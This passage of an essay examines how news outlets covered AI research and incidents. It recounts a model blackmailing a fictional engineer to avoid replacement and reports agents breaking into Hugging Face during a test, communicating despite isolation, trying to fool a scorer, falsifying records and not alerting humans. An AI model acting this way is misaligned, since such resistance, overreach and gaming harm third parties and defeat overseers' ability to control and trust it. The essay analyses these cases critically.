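The announcement soon led to a dispute over prior work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reported that Anthropic's finding matched research that a University of Copenhagen team had been sharing with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research there, called it "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

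Mestre's account supports the claim that the enzyme system exists, because it implies another group had found it too, but it weakens Anthropic's claim to have been first. If Mestre is also right about the human guidance, that weakens the claim that Claude led the work, which was the main reason the story made general news. A complete record of what people told the agents would do more to settle who led the work than further interviews would.

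Both headlines handled the uncertainty well. CNN put "Claude-led" in quotation marks, showing that the description was Anthropic's, and The Irish Times asked whether the AI had made the discovery "on its own", the point the scientists were arguing about. But these stories appeared after the original announcement, and readers who saw only the first reports would have missed the dispute.

### Money between AI companies and newsrooms

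News publishers also have financial ties to the companies they cover. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay the Financial Times, News Corp (which owns The Wall Street Journal) and Condé Nast (which owns Wired) to license their articles. The Journal reported that News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund Axios' expansion into four more cities. But The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission.

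Publishers' deals with OpenAI and lawsuits against it are documented conflicts of interest, and they create different incentives. A publisher with a deal may not want to upset a customer, while one that is suing benefits if the public believes that OpenAI takes other people's work.

The opinions that The Week collected on the Navier–Stokes proof show how hard it is to infer an effect on coverage from a conflict of interest. Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal marveled that AI was "suddenly insanely good at math", while Zeynep Tufekci took up the mathematicians' complaint in The New York Times. Both responses are what one would expect from their newspapers' financial interests. But Sophia Chen criticized OpenAI's "brute force" approach in Wired, whose owner has a deal with the company, and Axios put the controversy in its headline on the first day despite its own arrangement with OpenAI.

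The two newspapers also differed before either the deal or the lawsuit. In the articles from 2021 and 2022 that Vicsek and colleagues studied, the Journal already stressed the benefits of AI much more than the Times did. A fair test would compare the change in each outlet's coverage after its deal with the change at similar outlets that signed no deal. The main studies of tone compare countries, outlets and sources, but not publishers with and without deals.

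Donors pay for some AI reporting too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in established newsrooms and pays them. Its funders have included two safety-minded donors, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, who is also an investor in Anthropic, so it isn't obvious which kind of coverage would benefit him. Tarbell says that donors have no control over what its reporters write.

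Even when a newsroom keeps its editorial independence, a donor can change the news by paying for more reporting on a subject. But if Tarbell's reporters write more about AI risk than their colleagues, that could be because people who already care about the subject apply. Comparing their later work with that of applicants who narrowly missed a place would help separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, readers should know who pays for a reporter's work, but they can't infer from the funding that a story is wrong.

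## How safety tests and incidents become stories of AI out of control

AI companies also publish findings that make their own products look bad. A system card may describe threats a model made in a test, and an incident report may describe damage a model caused. Unless fear helps sell its products, a company has little reason to exaggerate these findings, so newsrooms probably add more of the exaggeration than they do in stories about mathematical breakthroughs. Two of the best-known cases are a May 2025 test that used a fictional blackmail scenario and a real break-in in July 2026.

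### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

The blackmail test takes up three paragraphs of the 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

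Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave only two choices, blackmail or accepting replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The test therefore shows what the model can do under pressure but doesn't measure how often it would do so in ordinary use.

The best-known figure, 84%, is how often Opus 4 attempted blackmail when the emails said that the new system would share its values and be more capable. Opus 4 did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic gave no figure for that version.

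Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic wrote that extreme actions such as blackmail were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model. This is compatible with the 84% figure, because a model can behave badly most of the time in a situation that almost never arises. Less reassuringly, Opus 4 attempted blackmail more often than earlier models, which also did so in a noticeable share of runs.

### From the card to the headline

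Axios covered the test briefly in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, and Nolan (2025) covered it at more length in Fortune's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*. Neither headline mentions a test, and the articles kept different qualifiers.

| Point in the system card | Axios | Nolan |
|---|---|---|
| The company and its emails were fictional | Kept | Kept |
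| Anthropic told the model to consider its goals | Lost | Kept |
| The model had only two choices | Lost | Kept |
| It preferred ethical means when it had them | Altered | Kept |
| Such behavior was rare and hard to elicit | Lost | Lost |
| It was more common than in earlier models | Lost | Lost |
| Outside testers examined an early version | Kept | Kept |

Axios wrote that the model "did start with less drastic efforts", which suggests that it pleaded first and then escalated. Anthropic had instead described a preference for pleading that didn't show because the scenario ruled pleading out.

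Nolan called the test "highly contrived" and explained nearly all of it, but wrote in the article's first sentence that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced". A reader who stopped there would mistake a result from one test for the model's general behavior.

Both articles also reported on Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic hired to test an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found that the model deceived people more than any other it had studied, and advised against releasing it. Axios quoted Apollo's list of ways the model had tried to undermine its developers, which included writing self-propagating worms. Axios ended the quotation just before Apollo's remark that these attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice".

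Neither article mentioned that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic thought the results came largely from a fault, which it later fixed, that made the early version too ready to obey harmful instructions. Still, Anthropic called the increase over the previous model "highly concerning" and had no results from the same tests on the finished model, so a reporter had good reason to include Apollo's warning.

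Other outlets changed more. Shibu's (2025) Entrepreneur article, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, turned a share of test runs into a prediction about the reader, though the line under the headline mentioned the forced choice between blackmail and deactivation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure in its headline without describing the scenario, and applied Apollo's finding to Claude without mentioning that it was about an early version. A headline in The Decoder described Claude blackmailing "an engineer", but the engineer was fictional.

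BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* also made the result sound like a general rule, but its opening sentence included the words "testing" and "sometimes". IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* opened with a warning that the line between tool and thinker was growing "dangerously thin", but later reported that the behavior was rare and hard to elicit. Keeping the main qualifier takes few words. *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* (Shein, 2025) did so with "simulated" and "fictional" in its first sentence.

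A month later, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models, including some from its competitors. In one experiment, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The 84% rate published in May and the 96% rate published in June came from different tests of the same model, but a reader who saw both might think the model had become worse. Fortune (2025) distinguished the tests by describing the system card's test as a separate, "highly engineered" experiment.

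### Blaming science fiction

The blackmail story was back in the news in May 2026, when Anthropic published research on what had caused the behavior. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as saying the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The researchers wrote that the model had "most likely" learned such behavior from science fiction.

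The headline leaves out "most likely", and "blames" makes the research sound like an excuse. Part of the explanation was how Anthropic trained its models to behave well after pretraining. According to Ars Technica, the company had relied on human feedback about chats for this stage, and considered it sufficient for models that people mostly chatted with. But it had launched Opus 4 as a model that could work alone for hours. If the training suited chatbots and the product was an agent, Anthropic shares the responsibility with novelists.

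The evidence about the cause is also weaker than the headline suggests. Anthropic's proposed remedy was to train models on invented stories in which an AI acts ethically. Such stories might improve a model's behavior regardless of what had caused the problem, so their success would be weak evidence about the cause. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the dystopian stories and one without.

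The 2025 system card contains a similar example involving research transcripts rather than novels. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because it had trained on the transcripts. Simon Willison quoted the passage at the time and noted that Anthropic would start tagging its published transcripts so that developers could exclude them from training data.

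### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion was real. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test to measure the most they could do. It wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers.

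OpenAI's announcement did not use the word "rogue", but several headlines attributed it to the company. Reuters ran *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), and Deutsche Welle ran *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), which it compiled from agency reports. A trade publication ran *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026). Scientific American went further by presenting the claim as an admission in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026).

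The articles gave more context than their headlines. Fatimah reported that the models were trying to meet the goal of a security test, but left out that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. Axios ran a plainer headline on the day of the announcement, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Outlets that rewrote the story added more drama. BGR's summary of *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System* (Hawkins, 2026) said the agent "took it upon itself" to attack. Engadget based its story on Reuters' reporting and put "rogue" in the headline, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026).

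Experts disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. Many readers will assume it means malicious goals. The article was careful, but Scientific American gave it a separate title for search engines that still called the agent "rogue".

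### What the investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident over six days in July and August. Two came from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an attack involving about 700 agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in its test isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

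The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. Each task asked an agent to break into some software and bring back hidden data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but expected the automated scorer to check how they had got the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

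The July stories about stolen answers were therefore wrong about the main motive, though many accurately repeated what OpenAI had said. Casey Newton acknowledged in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that he had made this error since the first reports. He also disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), doesn't fully settle the matter. It still lists looking up solutions online as a "primary driver", but also describes the agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer. METR's conclusion is limited too, because its investigators had too much text to read themselves and relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyze it. They did not notice the model misleading them, but could not rule it out.

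The findings make Hobbhahn's sense of "rogue" easier to defend. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as outside their task, yet over 90% of those already active on the main message board quickly joined in. A few briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. Still, the findings don't fit the film version, in which machines turn on their makers. In the cases the investigators saw, even when the agents tried to falsify records of their work, they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people.

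### Human words for software

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said the agents "built an organization" and "sacrificed their own". METR's report uses the more technical phrase "self-risking experiments" for cases where an agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others. Readers could easily take "sacrificed" to mean that the agents gave up lives they valued for a cause, when the agents were giving up a chance to pass a test.

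The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read history of the incident that described "brave comrades" and "civilizations" that rose and fell. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) collected complaints about such language. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". The economist Christian Catalini objected that the dramatic language hid the real cause, because companies had trained the models to solve this sort of problem.

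Catalini's objection is stronger because OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had increased during a training run for the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded them. Seth's comparison to water is less helpful because people can predict where water will go without reading any messages, while investigators had to read the agents' messages to learn what they were trying to do.

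Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Axios that it was "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without human-like language. Part of the difficulty is that the agents produced such language themselves, as when one wrote "Sacrifice rational". A reporter can quote this as text the model generated without adding that the model felt brave.

In *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (Columbia Journalism Review, October 2026), Anika Collier Navaroli shares Gebru and Bender's concern that human-like descriptions shift blame away from the system's designers. She quotes new Associated Press guidance that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The AP advises journalists to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

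That advice is useful even to a reporter who isn't sure whether a machine can understand anything. Reporters who followed it would have put OpenAI and its reduced safeguards near the top of every story. But Navaroli also compares the agents to a child who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, and asks whether anyone would say the child had gone "wild". The comparison makes "rogue" look silly by making the incident seem trivial, because the agents didn't just use a service meant for guests but broke into a company's live systems and took private data.

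Navaroli says that reporters borrow this language from the companies. That may often be true, but OpenAI's first announcement didn't use the word "rogue". It did use "hyperfocused", which also attributes a state of mind to software but suggests overeagerness rather than rebellion.

### Why "negligence" is also incomplete

James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis offers "company accidentally miscodes AI tool" as a duller but more accurate alternative to stories of AI going rogue. The first half of that phrase, which attributes the event to a company's accident, is reasonable for the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than a month before the attack. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a related problem on July 5 did not know how significant the May activity was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's monitoring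 flagged the attack on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack.

Experts who spoke to Stokel-Walker also saw lapses. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought OpenAI had neither contained nor monitored the models well. Joshua Saxe, who has worked on AI security at Meta, said this kind of testing was normal but had become risky because the models were so capable.

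"Miscodes", however, suggests that a programmer mistakenly told the agents to attack. Nobody told them to, and OpenAI hadn't intended them to work together. A story that reported only the poor security would be dismissive, because it would leave out that hundreds of agents cooperated, recognized that the target was out of bounds, and didn't alert anyone. An accurate headline could include both the agents' actions and the poor security: "OpenAI agents broke into another company during a test OpenAI failed to contain".

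OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself "and for the world". That wording is convenient for OpenAI because it presents one company's failure as everyone's problem. It is also partly true. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

### What makes these stories travel

The most popular versions of both stories have software with an intention, a victim and a familiar film plot. The blackmail test already had all three, because Anthropic's testers had invented an engineer with a secret and a machine facing shutdown. Shibu's headline made the reader the victim. Specialists also noticed the resemblance to fiction. Willison called the card's account of self-preservation "Proper science fiction", and a reporter for Fortune (2026) compared a printed report on the Hugging Face incident to a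 "strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

Other results in the same system card received less attention. Anthropic wrote that many of its most concerning findings involved early versions of Opus 4 that obeyed harmful instructions, including requests to help plan terrorist attacks. This happened partly because the company had accidentally left out a set of training data. Nolan mentioned the dangerous requests in the article's opening summary and in two later sentences, but not in the headline. An AI that helps a terrorist may be more dangerous than one that blackmails someone in a fictional scenario, but it is following a person's instructions, so it doesn't fit a story about AI out of control.

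The privacy group EPIC listed the Axios blackmail headline among headlines that treat AI as if it had intentions, and suggested that outlets may write such headlines to attract more views. That is plausible, but testing it requires experiments that change only the headline.

The essay *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* argues that this kind of storytelling also lets companies avoid questions. After the Bing chatbot's conversation with the New York Times columnist, it notes, the press spent a week on stories about the chatbot's feelings instead of asking why Microsoft had released it without proper testing. The argument applies less well to the Hugging Face case, because executives across the industry soon demanded explanations from OpenAI.

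### The cost of disclosure

A company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results gives reporters more material for alarming stories than one that doesn't. Willison pointed out in *Agentic Misalignment* that the 16-model study found blackmail was not unique to Claude. But the headlines in May had named only Claude. Readers could reasonably have concluded that it was the most dangerous chatbot, when it was singled out mainly because Anthropic had run the test and published the results.

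Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, described a social media backlash against Anthropic and worried that other companies would share less to avoid the same reaction. Goldman mentioned two recent lapses. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 with no system card. These lapses happened in March and April 2025, before the blackmail headlines, so the headlines cannot have caused them.

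Companies' later actions give little support to the worry that the blackmail stories would frighten them into silence. Anthropic published the larger study, with more blackmail results, within about a month of the bad headlines. A year later, its card for Claude Mythos Preview was twice as long as the one for Opus 4. The longer card is weaker evidence, because length doesn't guarantee candor and California now requires developers to publish some of this information.

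Bad publicity may have encouraged OpenAI to disclose more. Three days after the company's first announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It published the report on August 26, the same day as METR's. Platformer noted that no law had required OpenAI to reveal so much.

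OpenAI still controlled much of what outsiders could learn. It could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, citing intellectual property. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded the days after July 13, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid worse headlines, protect trade secrets or keep security weaknesses private, and its published reasons don't show which mattered most.

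In a footnote to their report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their investigation might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. This is the clearest evidence that fear of discouraging disclosure has affected what the public reads. The investigators stood by their main conclusions, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed without that concern.

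Outsiders cannot count the tests a company never ran or the incidents it kept quiet, so it would be hard for them to tell if companies began disclosing less. METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehavior systematically and have the most serious ones investigated further, ideally by independent researchers. If all the major developers published these logs in the same format, reporters could compare them, and the first company to admit a problem would be less likely to get all the negative coverage.

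## How studies become evidence that AI does not work

Public accounts also leave out the qualifiers in studies that find AI disappointing. In the summer of 2025, people began citing three such studies to support the view that Morris calls denial: a report on companies' AI projects, an Apple paper about puzzles, and a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI.

### The MIT report and the 95% figure

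On August 18, 2025, Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing (Estrada, 2025, *MIT report*). A pilot is a small trial that a company runs before deciding whether to adopt a tool. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that is designing an internet for AI agents.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, went through the report's numbers in a 2026 video. Of every 100 organizations surveyed, 60 had looked into custom AI tools, 20 had run a pilot and 5 had put a tool into successful use. The 95% therefore includes 80 organizations that never ran a pilot. Among the 20 that did, the success rate was 25%.

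The mistake began in the report, which called its result a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". Other outlets then broadened the claim. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes a Forbes headline, "95% of Enterprise AI Fails", which covers all business use of AI rather than just pilots of custom tools.

The report also defined success strictly. According to Wiblin, a tool succeeded only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a project that broke even counted as a failure. The trade publication BigDATAwire made the same criticism and noted that the report barely explained how it had calculated the 95% figure.

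The count behind the 95% headline excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The next day, Fortune (2025) ran a separate story on the report's finding that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Heavy use doesn't prove that chatbots save money, but a reader who saw only the 95% headline would not have guessed that chatbot use was so common.

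Estrada wrote that the research drew on 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. Wiblin found 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report, and it isn't clear where the larger numbers came from. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three companies. Three successes in 52 could reflect a true rate from about 2% to 16%. Wiblin's own figure of 25% is no more certain, because it would rest on about ten pilots, and three successes in ten could reflect a true rate from about 11% to 60%.

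Few reporters could have checked any of this at the time. The business author Tim Sanders wrote that the report could not be found when the story appeared, and that filling in NANDA's request form brought no reply. But the success rates in the Fortune story were a warning sign. AI tools bought from specialist vendors reportedly succeeded about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house a third as often, or about 22%. No mix of those two rates can produce an overall success rate of 5%. The report must have used a looser definition of success for that comparison, or one of the numbers was wrong.

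Three days later, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) included some of what the headlines had left out. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, explained that the report mostly attributed the failures to a "learning gap" rather than the quality of the models. Companies didn't know how to fit the tools into their work. Estrada had reported this too, below the headline. Kahn also warned that NANDA might benefit if companies concluded that current AI was failing and that they needed its agent technology, though he saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results.

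Technology shares fell that week, and many people blamed the report. Kahn thought investors were already looking for reasons to sell, and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said there was a bubble in AI start-ups. Earlier surveys with similar findings had not moved the market, including one from 2023 in which Capgemini, a consulting firm, found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production.

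According to Wiblin, Fortune never corrected the sample size, and the 95% became one of the most widely cited statistics in the backlash against AI. The report has too small a sample and is too vague to show how often AI pilots fail.

### Apple's puzzles

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several "reasoning" models, which generate a long working-out before they answer. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each attempted four kinds of puzzle of gradually increasing difficulty, with 25 tries at every puzzle size.

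In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but began to fail at eight disks, which take 255. Every model tested fell to about zero accuracy once the puzzle was large enough, and giving the models the solution method hardly helped. Near that point, they also generated less reasoning, though they were well below their length limits.

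The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems* (2025) referred in its subheading to a "pretty devastating" paper that raised doubts about the race to human-level AI. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) went further and reported that the findings suggest such systems "aren't truly reasoning at all".

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models did better than ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles of medium difficulty, so the extra working-out helped. They had not shown that AI does not work, and their limitations section says that the puzzles represent "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". But Apple encouraged the stronger reading with the paper's title and with an abstract that raised "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities",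 wording that still appears on Apple's web page for the paper. A later version drops "crucial" and "true".

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared on June 10. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing and made two main objections. The simpler one concerns a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat. If the boat holds only three people, six or more pairs cannot all cross under the rules, yet Apple had counted the models' failure to do so against them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the puzzles and confirmed that some had no solution.

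That error was embarrassing, but it doesn't explain all of the models' failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves, and typically broke a rule after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that river puzzles of this size are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the model's training data.

Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of room to write their answers. Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and Apple allowed up to 64,000 of them. The first version of the reply assumed that a model had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would use up the allowance at six or seven disks. Lawsen later corrected this. At about ten tokens per move, a single list for eight disks takes 2,550 tokens, and even 12 disks would fit. In the corrected reply, Lawsen argues that the models chose to stop early, and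 quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Small slips adding up over a long answer explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it. If a model completes 31 moves without error 96% of the time and keeps slipping at the same rate, it would complete 255 moves about 71% of the time, which is well above zero.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports Apple on token limits, concluding that they were not the main constraint. In its Tower of Hanoi tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models had 30,000 tokens, and none of their answers was cut off.

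Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. This test is different from Apple's and easier, because textbooks often use the Tower of Hanoi to teach programming. The result still fits Apple's finding that supplying the method made no difference. The models seem to have had a method for solving the puzzle but could not reliably write out hundreds of steps. This is a real weakness, but it does not show that their thinking is an illusion.

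Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who already considered language models "over-hyped junk". Gary Marcus had asked in a headline whether it was "a knockout blow for LLMs". Information Age reported that he also told readers the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". The paper's narrow finding about how the tested models performed on its puzzles has held up fairly well. The paper has done badly as a forecast, since AI systems were proving famous conjectures in mathematics within a year and a half.

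### METR's trial of AI coding tools

The third study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), was a randomized experiment that METR ran with 16 programmers. They had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly chose which ones the programmer could use AI for.

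The programmers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed than when it was not. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been trivial or severe.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts who knew the design of the study had also predicted savings: 39% for those in economics and 38% for those in machine learning.

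METR expected people to conclude from its finding that AI tools slowed programmers down that the tools are useless. In a post about science communication, METR (2025) described how it tried to prevent this. It thought many people would see only the main chart, so it considered a chart title saying that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. That finding was statistically stronger and more likely to hold elsewhere. But METR decided that leaving out the slowdown would hide a real result, especially since it conflicted with METR's earlier work on how fast AI was improving. It kept "slows down" in the title and added as many qualifiers as it could, including the programmers' experience and the size of their projects.

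Becker and colleagues also wrote in the paper that the results do not imply that AI is useless in other realistic settings, or that future models would fail to speed up the same programmers. Someone who cites the trial as proof that "AI slows down programmers" leaves out the dates, the tools and the type of programmer. Other readers had made the opposite mistake and overstated what AI can do. When METR published a study of the length of tasks AI can complete, many readers applied the result to tasks of every kind, though METR had tested only software tasks that a computer could score.

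METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the returning programmers finished their tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new programmers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

The larger problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which are the ones where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. For these reasons, METR (2026) called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement. METR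 still thought that programmers were probably getting more out of AI than a year earlier, and that the true benefit was larger than its estimates.

People misread the follow-up in both directions. Bowley (2026) complained in *METR’s developer productivity research* that posts claiming METR had now found an 18% productivity boost left out nearly everything METR had written about the quality of the data. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reported that the follow-up left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged", although it had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR may have caused the confusion by writing of "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could easily take for a slowdown.

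METR is now redesigning the experiment. The 2025 result is still good evidence about early-2025 tools used by experts on familiar code, but nobody has an equally good estimate for late-2026 tools.

### Old models in new papers

All three studies describe AI as it was in 2024 or early 2025, and people still cite them. Academic research has the same problem on a much larger scale. *Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, measured it across 12,668 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education.

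This comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is set at 150. A single score means little, but the difference between two scores shows how far apart the models are in general ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from a more powerful line, scores 149.9, a gap of 7.9 points.

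In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test, about 1.3 times the gap between those two Claude models. The gap between tested and available models grew by about four points a year.

The direction of this result is secure, but its size depends on an assumption about test dates. Fewer than one in five papers with readable full text stated when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date six months before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the gap was 3.52 points, but those papers may have been unusually careful in other ways, including their choice of model.

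The most extreme cases are uncertain too. The audit classified 185 papers from 2026 as testing GPT-3.5 or older, but only 33 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others referred to "ChatGPT" without a version, which the audit treated as GPT-3.5, so some may have tested a newer model.

Researchers often leave the model's name out of their conclusions before journalists report them. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. In their invented example, a hospital study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without web search or other tools. The abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Their audit did not follow real papers into the news, so it can't show how often news reports repeat these generalizations.

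The Apple paper shows how quickly such a result can age, even when researchers publish promptly.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Between February and early June 2025 | Apple tested it on the puzzles |
| June 2025 | Apple published the paper |
| June 9, 2025 | The Guardian reported an accuracy collapse in "advanced AI" |
| The same day | The best models available included OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 |
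| August 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5, eight points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the index |

Apple had moved fast by academic standards, but it had not tested o3, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5. The closest model it tested was o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. Information Age mentioned that newer reasoning models had come out since the tests, which many readers of a headline about "advanced AI" would not have known. Two months later, anyone repeating that headline was describing a model eight points behind the best. The headline was out of date but not necessarily false, because the newer models might have failed the same puzzles. Lawsen tried them only on the programming version.

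A better model will probably pass any test that an older model passed, and it may also pass tests that the older model failed. A paper reporting that AI can do something therefore usually stays true, while one reporting that it can't may be out of date within months. Even if both kinds of paper lagged equally behind current models, the literature as a whole would understate what AI can do.

Researchers don't seem to be choosing weak models to get bad results. Gringras and Salahshoor expected negative papers to use models further behind the frontier than positive papers did, but found no evidence of this. They didn't repeat any of the tests with better models, so they stress that a paper's use of an older model doesn't show that its conclusions are wrong.

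### The case for reporting disappointing results

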